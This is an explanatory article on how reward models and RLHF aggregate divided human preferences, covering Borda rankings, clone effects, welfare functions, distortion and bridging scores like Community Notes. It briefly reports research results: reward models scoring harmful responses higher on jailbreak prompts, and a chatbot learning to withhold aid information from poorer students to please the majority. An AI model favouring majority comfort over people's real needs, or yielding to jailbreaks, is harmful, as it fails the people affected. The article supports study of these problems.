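B's lead follows from a general result. If every response has its own free score and raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit always ranks responses by their Borda scores. To prove this, let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z.

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss from the comparisons between y and z in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
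2. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero for each response. Otherwise, moving that response's score would reduce the loss further. The predicted shares for y, added over all its opponents, therefore equal the actual shares. In the table, A's predicted shares are 42% and 78%, which add up to 120%, as do its actual shares of 60% and 60%.
3. The sum of y's actual shares is its Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents.
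4. Define f(t) as the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses z, including y itself. Comparing y with itself adds exactly one half, so f(r(y)) is the sum of y's actual shares plus one half.
5. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in step 2 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to chatbot training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

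They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's personal rankings, so it misses any strength of feeling that doesn't change the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. They also see a risk in giving strong feelings their full weight, because the method may then cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

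A single score also hides how divided people are. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of test cases built around jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so in under 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One version of the new method scored the harmful response higher in 32% of cases when responses were compared by their average scores. Comparing them by the low end of their ranges reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This works because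 a response that rates highly on one standard and badly on the other has a wide range, so its low end is low.

### The same loss with majority labels

If the developer first replaces each set of votes with its majority label, the same loss puts A first, in line with the Copeland rule. However, no set of scores is now best, because each pair's labels are unanimous and widening the gaps always makes them more probable. The scores therefore grow without limit. The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where the developer chooses λ. With one label per pair and λ = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ = 0.01 they are 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The developer's choice of λ therefore determines how large the gaps are and how strongly training will favour A, although the order still comes from the raters.

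Regularisation does not change the Borda ranking when the developer keeps the individual votes, because it adds λt to the function f in the proof and the sum still increases with t.

### Near-duplicates can change the winner

Because the fit follows Borda's count, it is also sensitive to clones, which are responses nearly identical to another in the set. Suppose one of the four people who ranked the responses B, C, A switches to A, B, C, making the split seven to three. A has 14 Borda points, B has 13 and C has 3. If the developer then adds a paraphrase of C, which everyone ranks just below the original, B overtakes A by 23 points to 21.

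| Response | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 21 |
| B | 13 | 23 |
| C | 3 | 13 |
| Copy of C | – | 3 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. All ten people prefer B to the copy, so B gains ten points, while A gains only seven. A copy of A would instead have widened A's lead. Chatbots produce many versions of some answers and few of others, so the winner may depend on how the developer happened to generate the list.

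Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness even with regularisation, and propose a remedy. They place every response in a space where similar responses are close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. The developer then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both responses. If C and its copy each get half of C's old weight, beating either earns half a point, which returns A to 14 points and B to 13.

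In practice, a response and its near-copy can together receive slightly more weight than the response had alone. In an example by Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a square with sides of length 1, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025, for a total of 0.42. The excess shrinks as the copy moves closer, and the researchers prove that the change in the fitted scores also shrinks towards zero.

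The researchers also tried the method on text. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The ordinary fit scored romantic descriptions highest on average, but after the researchers added near-copies, it scored descriptions of art highest. The weighted fit's scores barely changed. The researchers built this example to show that the problem can occur, and say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

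The remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity. A common measure is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model can produce from text. If the embeddings of "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" are close together, the weighting will treat opposite instructions as duplicates. A page of gibberish, meanwhile, may have no close neighbours and so receive a large weight, which gives extra credit to any response that beats it. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method shifts the work from finding duplicates to specifying when two responses count as close.

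### How a fitted score can reverse a unanimous preference

Borda's count never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less, but a real reward model can. The model calculates all scores from features of the text using one shared formula, so it can't set each response's score independently.

The simplest such formula multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, which makes it linear. In the invented example below, the features are detail and warmth, each from 0 to 100. Six people always prefer the more detailed response and four always prefer the warmer one. All ten compare every pair. The last column gives the best linear fit, with L fixed at 0.

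| Response | Detail | Warmth | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80 | 0 | 18 | 0.51 |
| K | 20 | 40 | 16 | 0.26 |
| L | 10 | 90 | 8 | 0 |
| M | 11 | 91 | 18 | −0.004 |

M is warmer and more detailed than L, so all ten people prefer M. The Borda count ties M with J for first place, but the linear fit ranks M last.

The fitted score gives warmth a negative weight, although nobody dislikes warmth. In every pair that divides the raters, the more detailed response is also the colder one, so a linear score can account for the six-to-four majorities by rewarding detail or by penalising warmth. Because all these pairs have the same split, the loss is lowest when their score gaps are similar. The differences in warmth between J, K and L are 40, 50 and 90, while the differences in detail are 10, 60 and 70. Warmth gives the more even gaps, so it gets most of the weight. The unanimous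 comparison between L and M can't correct this, because they differ by only one point on each feature, and ranking them wrongly adds hardly more to the loss than predicting an even split would.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such cases exist for nearly every convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking. Fitting to majority labels doesn't solve the problem either. A linear fit to these labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever a linear score can produce it, but they also prove that any linear method that uses only the majority results must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Their own method ranks responses from the top down. For each place, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear score could put there without contradicting a unanimous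 preference.

More flexible formulas can fail in the same way. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their weights. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Their counterexamples use more responses as the formula becomes more flexible, from four for a linear score to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten, so a flexible model needs a more elaborate coincidence to go wrong. The theorems show that failures are possible but do not establish that they are frequent.

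Large reward models have far more than two features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for a model built on Mistral 7B, a small open language model. With that many features, a linear formula can set the scores of about 4,000 responses independently, provided the responses have sufficiently distinct features. Preference datasets often hold more responses than that, so some scores still depend on others. Developers usually train the features too, which makes the formula more flexible than a linear one.

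Large groups of raters rarely all agree, so the failure matters less in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One response may well beat another on all three, and a score that ranks the better response lower is hard to defend.

They also find that a linear fit respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length, provided that at least two raters differ. Making the lengths equal means rescaling the difference between each pair of responses so that small differences count as much as large ones. Rescaling alone puts M above L in the example above, but it isn't always enough. Even with ideal data, the fit can overrule majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead proposes an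 algorithm for linear reward models that violates fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

### Choices the developer has to make

A developer who fits a shared score has to decide whether to compute the loss from individual votes or from majority labels. If the dataset stores only the majority labels, the developer has to use those.

The choice of comparisons matters as much. The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, but *Aggregation* warns that annotation projects may oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones. In the original ten-person example, A and B tie if the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, and A comes first if the developer collects more than that. Collecting extra votes on the closest pairs could therefore change the winner even if no rater changes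 an answer. The developer can prevent this by weighting the comparisons so that each pair counts equally, or can at least record why some pairs received more.

Regularisation needs more care in a real reward model than the Borda proof suggests. When each response has its own free score, regularisation changes only the gaps between scores. When a shared formula produces the scores, it limits the total size of the feature weights, and frequent or large differences use up most of that limit. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with one rater and three responses in which a fixed limit on the weights alone reverses one of the rater's own preferences. A developer can refit with several values of λ and check whether any ranking changes, particularly where raters were unanimous.

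Removing exact copies is easy and uncontroversial. Handling near-copies requires either weighting responses or grouping similar ones, and both depend on a measure of similarity. Grouping also collects more comparisons for each group, since a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. One can test the effect of near-copies directly by adding paraphrases of some responses, refitting the model and checking whether the other scores change.

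The developer has to decide how much weight to give each rater. The pooled loss weights every comparison equally, so someone who judges 500 pairs has 50 times the influence of someone who judges ten. Dividing each person's loss by the number of pairs they judged gives everyone the same total weight, but it makes the score depend more on people who gave few answers. Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense for prompts with right answers, where the developer can check raters' answers against known cases. On questions of taste or politics, it would give the most influence to people who agree with the rest of the pool.

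## Maximising a stated measure of the population's welfare

A developer can estimate how good each response is for each person or group, then combine these utilities with a welfare function. This lets the developer decide how much a minority's loss should count before merging everyone's answers, whereas fitting one shared score merges them first. The utilities are hard to estimate because the usual data, one choice between two responses per person, often isn't enough to determine them.

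### The sum, the minimum and the product

For a fixed group of people, the sum of everyone's utilities ranks responses in the same order as the mean. The minimum is the utility of the worst-off person, and judging responses by it is an idea usually linked to the philosopher John Rawls. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the utilities, so raising one person's utility from 1 to 2 improves it as much as raising another's from 5 to 10. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so the product ranks the equal outcome higher.

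If we treat the ten people's ratings as utilities, all three functions pick B. Now suppose nine people hold the majority's view and only one holds the minority's. The table gives the product as a geometric mean (here, its tenth root), which keeps it on the rating scale without changing the order of the options.

| Split | Welfare function | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six and four | Sum (as a mean) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 | B |
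| Six and four | Minimum | 0 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Six and four | Product | 0 | 7.4 | 3.1 | B |
| Nine and one | Sum (as a mean) | 9.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 | A |
| Nine and one | Minimum | 0 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Nine and one | Product | 0 | 7.1 | 2.2 | B |

With the nine-to-one split, the sum is now highest for A, because choosing B would take three points from each of nine people and give the tenth person eight. The minimum and the product are still highest for B because one person rated A at 0. Both even rank C above A, although nine of the ten people rate A at 10 and C at 2. The veto objection is that both functions would still rank A last if a million people loved it and one person gave it a zero.

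The veto under the product also depends on where the scale starts. If the same ten people use a scale from 1 to 11, which raises every rating by one point, A's geometric mean goes from 0 to 8.7 and B's from 7.1 to 8.1. A now wins under the product, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding as little as 0.4 points to every rating would have been enough. The product therefore makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning, such as how well off a person would be with no answer at all.

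Supporters of the sum can cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify its objective. According to the theorem, if a group's collective preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and someone who cares about equality for its own sake can reject the premise that collective preferences should obey those axioms.

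One formula covers all three functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, took it from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities and α is the degree of inequality aversion. Setting α to 0 gives the mean. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the minimum. In the nine-to-one case, A wins as long as α is below about 0.69 and B wins above that. Two people who disagree about A and B can thus express their disagreement as a number.

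*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers another compromise, the mean minus k times the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's utilities spread). In the nine-to-one case, A scores 9.0 − 3.0k and B scores 7.1 − 0.3k, so B wins once k exceeds about 0.7. A utility of zero has no special effect, and adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the ranking. But the measure can penalise a response for benefiting someone. If ten people rate one response at 5, and another response is just as good for nine of them and worth 10 to the tenth, any k above one third gives the first response the higher score, even though nobody prefers it.

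### Systems built on welfare functions

Bakker and colleagues built their system at DeepMind to help small groups find agreement. Four or five people in Britain each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model used each member's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest predicted welfare. When welfare was defined as the mean predicted agreement, every member at least mildly agreed with the chosen draft 41% of the time on questions that had divided the group.

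Switching between the mean, the product and the minimum made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the most reluctant member. One possible reason is that a model trained to write consensus statements rarely produces a draft as divisive as response A. Another is that the researchers trained the reward model on choices between pairs of drafts, which they derived from each person's ratings. Such choices show the gaps between one person's scores but not their level. The mean still ranks the drafts correctly without the levels, but the minimum and the product need them. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of welfare function doesn't matter.

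*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group of raters is worst off. Before this training, its algorithm alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting a separate reward model for each group. The method addresses a weakness of single reward models, which the paper proves must fit a group worse the smaller and more distinctive it is. In a demonstration with film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A chatbot trained on one shared reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. *MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing rewards makes max-min training unstable, and that several reward models take more computation than one.

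Protecting groups instead of individuals weakens the veto, but the result then depends on how the developer draws the groups. In the nine-to-one case, B wins if the lone dissenter forms a separate group. If the developer instead splits the ten people into two groups of five, the dissenter's group gives A an average of 8 and B an average of 7.2, while the other group gives A 10 and B 7. The lowest group average is then 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins.

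Comparing the groups' levels also requires a common zero, which Wojtowicz and colleagues supply by measuring impact. A person's impact is how much better off the AI system leaves that person than if it had chosen between the two options at random. For one question, it is

g × (p − ½),

where g is the person's utility for the first option minus that for the second, and p is the chance that the system picks the first. In the nine-to-one case, a system that always chooses A over B gives each of the nine an impact of +1.5 and the tenth person −4. The developer can maximise the total while limiting how much anyone may lose. If nobody may lose more than one point, the system can choose A at most 62.5% of the time, which leaves the nine with a gain of 0.375 each.

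Maximising the smallest impact is a special case of their method. On this single question it leads to a coin toss, because any other choice makes someone worse off than chance. Maximising the smallest raw rating led to B, so changing the zero point has changed the answer again. Over many questions there is more room for compromise, because a person who loses on one can win on another. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best trade-off is easy to compute if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options.

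A welfare function can also guide whose opinions to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with an AI model's guesses about many people's choices and a budget for collecting true answers to a fifth of the questions. Utility here means how accurately the training data represents a person, not how much that person likes the chatbot. The algorithm repeatedly collects whichever answer adds most to estimated welfare. It adds 0.5 to every utility so that one person's zero would not override everyone else's utility. In the more egalitarian of their two main settings, an answer from someone with a utility of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative answer from someone with a utility of 0.9.

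With that setting, the purchased answers closed 75 to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between chatbots trained only on the AI's guesses and those trained only on true answers. However, the test used synthetic personas with generated preferences. Real people's answers may be harder to predict, and the experiment doesn't show whether real people would be happier with the resulting chatbot.

### What averaging does to a minority

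Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a proposal for using data from the Moral Machine, a survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare. The proposal gives each participant a list of weights for features of an outcome, averages the lists, and has the car choose the outcome that scores higher under the averaged weights. If a person's utility is the weighted sum of those features, averaging the lists is the same as averaging utilities.

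Feffer and colleagues simplify the population to two groups, each with a single shared list of weights. They treat each list as an arrow of length 1, so that both groups feel equally strongly overall. Let s be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the two arrows. The average arrow then points at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

tan ψ = s sin φ / (1 − s + s cos φ).

If the possible dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the cases on which the groups disagree. For example, when the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and a 40% minority wins 37% of those. When the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree on five cases in six, and the same minority wins only 26% of those. The minority's share of disputed cases won is always below its share of the population, and the gap grows as the two groups'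 values move apart.

This minority would do even worse under a majority vote on each case, because it would never win. If a randomly chosen person decided each case, the minority would win exactly 40% of the disputes. Averaging also loses its advantage over voting if people don't report honestly. The majority can always shift its reported weights until the average matches its true preferences, so it wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

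### What one comparison per person can reveal

All these methods need utilities, but many preference datasets contain only one anonymous choice from each person. Suppose ten people compare responses Y and Z and, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a person who rates one response a point higher picks it 73% of the time. One person rates Y at 10 and Z at 0. The other nine rate Y at 0 and Z at 0.22. The first person almost always picks Y, each of the others picks Z about 56% of the time, and overall the choices split evenly, although Y's total utility is 10 and Z's is about 2. If the labels were swapped, Z would be the better response but the choices would still split evenly, so no number of these single comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

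The problem arises because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The first person's gap is about 45 times as large as each of the others', but it moves the probability only nine times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can make identical choices but differ in total welfare whenever the relation between utility gaps and choice probabilities is not a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the conclusion to direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model and also cannot reliably find the responses with the highest average utility.

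Ge and colleagues show that stronger assumptions can solve the problem for the sum. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that everyone's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can sample many people and pose comparisons in any direction of the feature space. One comparison per person is then enough. Roughly, the developer subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen response's, scales these differences to equal length, and averages them over comparisons in random directions. This average points in the same direction as the population's average weights. The equal-length assumption rules out populations like the one above, in which one person cares far more than the other nine. If strength of feeling does vary, the method still treats it as equal for everyone.

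Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequal the utilities are. If a question splits people evenly, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each side. Asking each person about two similar pairs would help distinguish these cases. Indifferent people's answers would match about half the time, while people with strong views would nearly always take the same side twice. Ge and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of rater types, and therefore any welfare function of their utilities. One question per person is also enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. To use two comparisons, a developer must record which answers came from the same person, but preference datasets often omit this.

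### How much welfare a method can lose

A method may still do reasonably well without knowing the exact utilities. Its distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of the main training methods. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and η describes how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. With η = 1, someone who rates one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one only 73% of the time. With η = 10, as in the example of Y and Z, a gap of 0.1 produces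 the same 73%.

If each person gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The proof uses populations like the one above, in which a few people strongly prefer one response among many. Every comparison splits evenly, so a method can only guess which response that is. Nash learning, which seeks responses that no alternative beats on average, achieves this limit exactly. For Bradley–Terry training, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most D(η)² and, for large η, at least about η, which is twice that of Nash learning.

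| η | Chance of picking a response rated 1 over one rated 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (the best possible) | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee thus gets worse as answers become more reliable, because people who always pick their favourite make the same choice whether their preference is slight or strong. When people sometimes pick the response they like less, the share who choose each response gives some indication of how strongly they prefer one to the other.

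The argument for Nash learning is short. Write W(x) for the average utility of x.

1. The curve σ lies between two straight lines, so the share of people who prefer x to y, minus one half, is at most η(L × W(x) − ℓ × W(y)). Here L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η.
2. The Nash solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative, including the one with the highest welfare. It follows that L × W(Nash) − ℓ × W(best) cannot be negative.
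3. The ratio W(best)/W(Nash) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η).

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how well they do against an average opponent rather than the best alternative. The proof must therefore use the first step twice, which produces the square.

Developers also limit how far training may move a chatbot from its original behaviour. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best chatbot within that limit, but the distortion of Bradley–Terry training can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons although the original chatbot almost never gives it. Fitting the scores to these comparisons makes that response's score accurate but puts the other two in the wrong order. The limit prevents the chatbot from giving the first response often, so training has to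 choose between the other two.

A method with a better worst-case guarantee can still do worse for a particular population. In the original ten-person example, Nash learning picks A, which has a mean of 6.0, while Bradley–Terry training picks B, which has the highest possible mean, 7.4. The ratio of the two means is 1.23. Distortion describes the least favourable population, so a developer also needs evidence about how often real populations come close to it.

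The guarantee also covers only the population's average, so a particular group may do much worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the chatbot respond differently to different groups of users. Their algorithm keeps a set of response probabilities for each group and combines them for users who belong to several. With enough data, it achieves the bound D(η) for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and it still needs only one comparison per person. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method works only where different people can receive different answers, so it can't be used to choose a company's published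 rules for its chatbot, which have to be the same for everyone.

### Choices the developer has to make

When choosing the welfare function, the developer can calculate which response wins for a range of values of α. If the same response wins throughout, the developer doesn't need to defend an exact value. If the winner changes, as it does at 0.69 in the nine-to-one case, the developer can publish that threshold and defend choosing a value above or below it.

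The utility scale needs a zero and a unit, and the three welfare functions depend on them differently. The table shows the effect of changing one person's ratings while everyone else's stay the same.

| Change to one person's ratings | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a point to each | Same ranking | Ranking may change | Ranking may change |
| Double each | Ranking may change | Ranking may change | Same ranking |

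A common remedy is to rescale each person's ratings so that their least favourite response gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. This stops people from gaining influence by using the ends of the scale, but it also gives someone who barely cares the same range as someone who cares deeply. Rescaling also works badly with the product, which becomes zero for every response that anybody ranks last. In the ten-person example, this would rule out both A and C.

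Rescaling assumes a particular way of comparing one person's utility with another's, and no set of choices or ratings can show whether that assumption is right. Bakker and colleagues say they assume utilities are comparable "for simplicity". A developer can still test how much the result depends on this assumption. In the nine-to-one case, A has the higher sum unless a point matters more than 3.4 times as much to the tenth person as to each of the others. Most people would probably accept A if the question concerned the style of a joke, but not if the tenth person was the only one with a medical condition that made A dangerous.

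The developer must also choose group weights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the standard formula for a population average, which weights each group by its share of the population. Weighting the groups equally instead would reverse the sum's decision in the nine-to-one case, giving A 5.0 and B 7.5, because the lone dissenter would count as much as the other nine together. The formula also assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group. If a developer weights by age and by religion and adds the results, some people count more than others.

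The developer needs to check each group's result separately, whatever the weights. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of people in the first and 20% in the second prefer a certain option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right.

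## Scoring agreement between groups that usually disagree

Checking each group's result separately can expose a response that one group loves and another hates. Bridging methods build that check into the objective by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree, so a response can't win just by pleasing one large group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to YourView, an Australian policy forum that adopted it in 2012. Polis and Community Notes later developed their own versions, with Community Notes replacing majority rule in 2022.

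### Why approval from both sides may mean more

One argument for scoring agreement between opposing groups is that it is better evidence of quality than approval from one side. A rater may approve of a fact-check because it is accurate or because it embarrasses the other side. Either reason could explain approval from only one side, but partisanship is a poor explanation when both sides approve. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's builders recalls wanting, from the very beginning, notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because both sides can believe the same false thing.

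Needing the other side's approval also gives authors a reason to stick to facts, and Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* credits the system with this effect. The article also quotes the researcher Aviv Ovadya, who in 2022 asked readers to imagine Facebook rewarding posts that led to "positive interactions across diverse audiences".

For AI behaviour, the main argument is about legitimacy, because people on every side have to live with the same default rules. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten OpenAI-funded teams learned from testing ways to set such rules. In every session, one team found a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with.

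### The lowest approval rate, and Polis's product

The simplest formula needs a list of groups, such as age bands or political parties. For each item s, the developer finds the share of each group G that agrees, written a(s, G), and takes the lowest:

minimum agreement(s) = the smallest a(s, G) over all groups G.

In the ten-person example, count a rating of 6 or more as approval. The six then approve of A and B, and the four approve of B and C. If the developer declares the six as one group and the four as another, B scores 100%, and A and C each score 0%.

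This formula doesn't include group size. If nine people hold the majority's view and one holds the minority's, A still scores 0. The minority veto therefore applies to groups too. If a rule needs 66% approval in every group, and one group makes up 1% of the population, just over a third of that group, or about one person in 300 overall, can block the rule.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens to a blocked item. On Community Notes, the post appears without a note. A chatbot has to respond somehow, so if the raters block every proposed rule on a subject, its behaviour there depends on its earlier training or the developer's existing policy. A veto therefore favours whoever set the default, and a developer who uses one should at least tell the raters what the default is.

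Polis uses a different formula, group-informed consensus, which multiplies the groups' approval rates instead of taking the lowest. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, write it as

consensus(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …,

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group votes "agree". Someone who votes "pass" therefore lowers the score as much as someone who disagrees.

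Polis doesn't ask people which group they belong to. It finds the groups from their votes, in two steps:

1. Principal components analysis finds the directions in which people's voting records differ most, and places each person on a two-dimensional map.
2. The k-means method puts a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.

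In the ten-person example, this separates the six from the four because they vote differently on A and C. B does not affect the grouping, since everyone approves of it. The product is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, so here too a single group can veto an option if all its members oppose it.

The product of the groups' approval rates falls as groups are added. An item with 90% approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. Splitting one group into two identical halves also lowers the score, because that group's approval rate is then counted twice. The minimum approval rate across groups stays the same in both examples.

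### The Community Notes model

The third formula does without separate groups and places raters and items on a scale. It predicts each rating as

rating ≈ μ + rater intercept + item intercept + (rater factor × item factor).

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater intercept is how readily a person approves of items in general. The rater factor is the person's position on the main line of disagreement, which on Community Notes is roughly left to right. The item factor shows which side the item appeals to. The item intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it serves as the bridging score. Least squares fitting finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors.

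The ten-person example is easy to solve by hand if we fix the six raters' factors at +1 and the other four's at −1, and set μ and the rater intercepts to zero. Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0. Let i be an item's intercept and f its factor. For A, the six approve, so i + f = 1, and the four disapprove, so i − f = 0, which makes i and f both 0.5. For B, i + f and i − f both equal 1, so i is 1 and f is 0, which gives B the higher bridging score.

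If nine people are at +1 and one is at −1, the two equations for A don't change, so its intercept stays at 0.5. A's approval rises from 60% to 90%, but all the new support comes from the camp that already liked it.

With fixed camps, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, whatever their sizes. It therefore penalises low approval from one camp less than the other formulas do. The table adds two invented items, D and E.

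| Item | Approval in first camp | Approval in second camp | Minimum | Product | Item intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 95% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| E | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The minimum ranks E above D, while the other two formulas rank D above E. An item that half of each camp approved of would have an intercept of 0.5, the same as A. The intercept alone doesn't show whether an item divides people along the scale or gets middling approval in each camp, so a developer should look at the factor too.

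### What the penalties and the zero point change

Real systems also regularise the fit. Energize AI (2023), a company that adapted the Community Notes model to write guidelines for AI, published code in which each rating adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of the item's intercept and 0.03 times the size of its factor, with similar penalties for raters. Because intercepts are penalised more heavily than factors, the fit attributes approval to the divide between the camps where it can, and only the remainder to the intercept. Applying these item penalties to the example, with the camps still fixed, gives the following intercepts.

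| Split | A, no penalty | A, with penalties | B, no penalty | B, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six and four | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Nine and one | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

B's score falls to 0.73 in the lopsided case, although all ten people approve of it. For the nine people on one side, a high intercept and a high factor predict the same ratings, and only the tenth person's rating distinguishes them. The fit therefore moves some of B's approval into the factor, which is penalised less than the intercept. This is a cautious way to score an item with hardly any raters from one side, but it means the split between the sides does affect the score.

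The scale's zero point has a larger effect. An item's intercept is the predicted approval of a hypothetical rater whose factor is zero, so someone has to choose where zero is. In each row below, the two camps are two units apart and the model predicts every approval perfectly.

| Position of the six | Position of the four | A's intercept | B's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
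| +0.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

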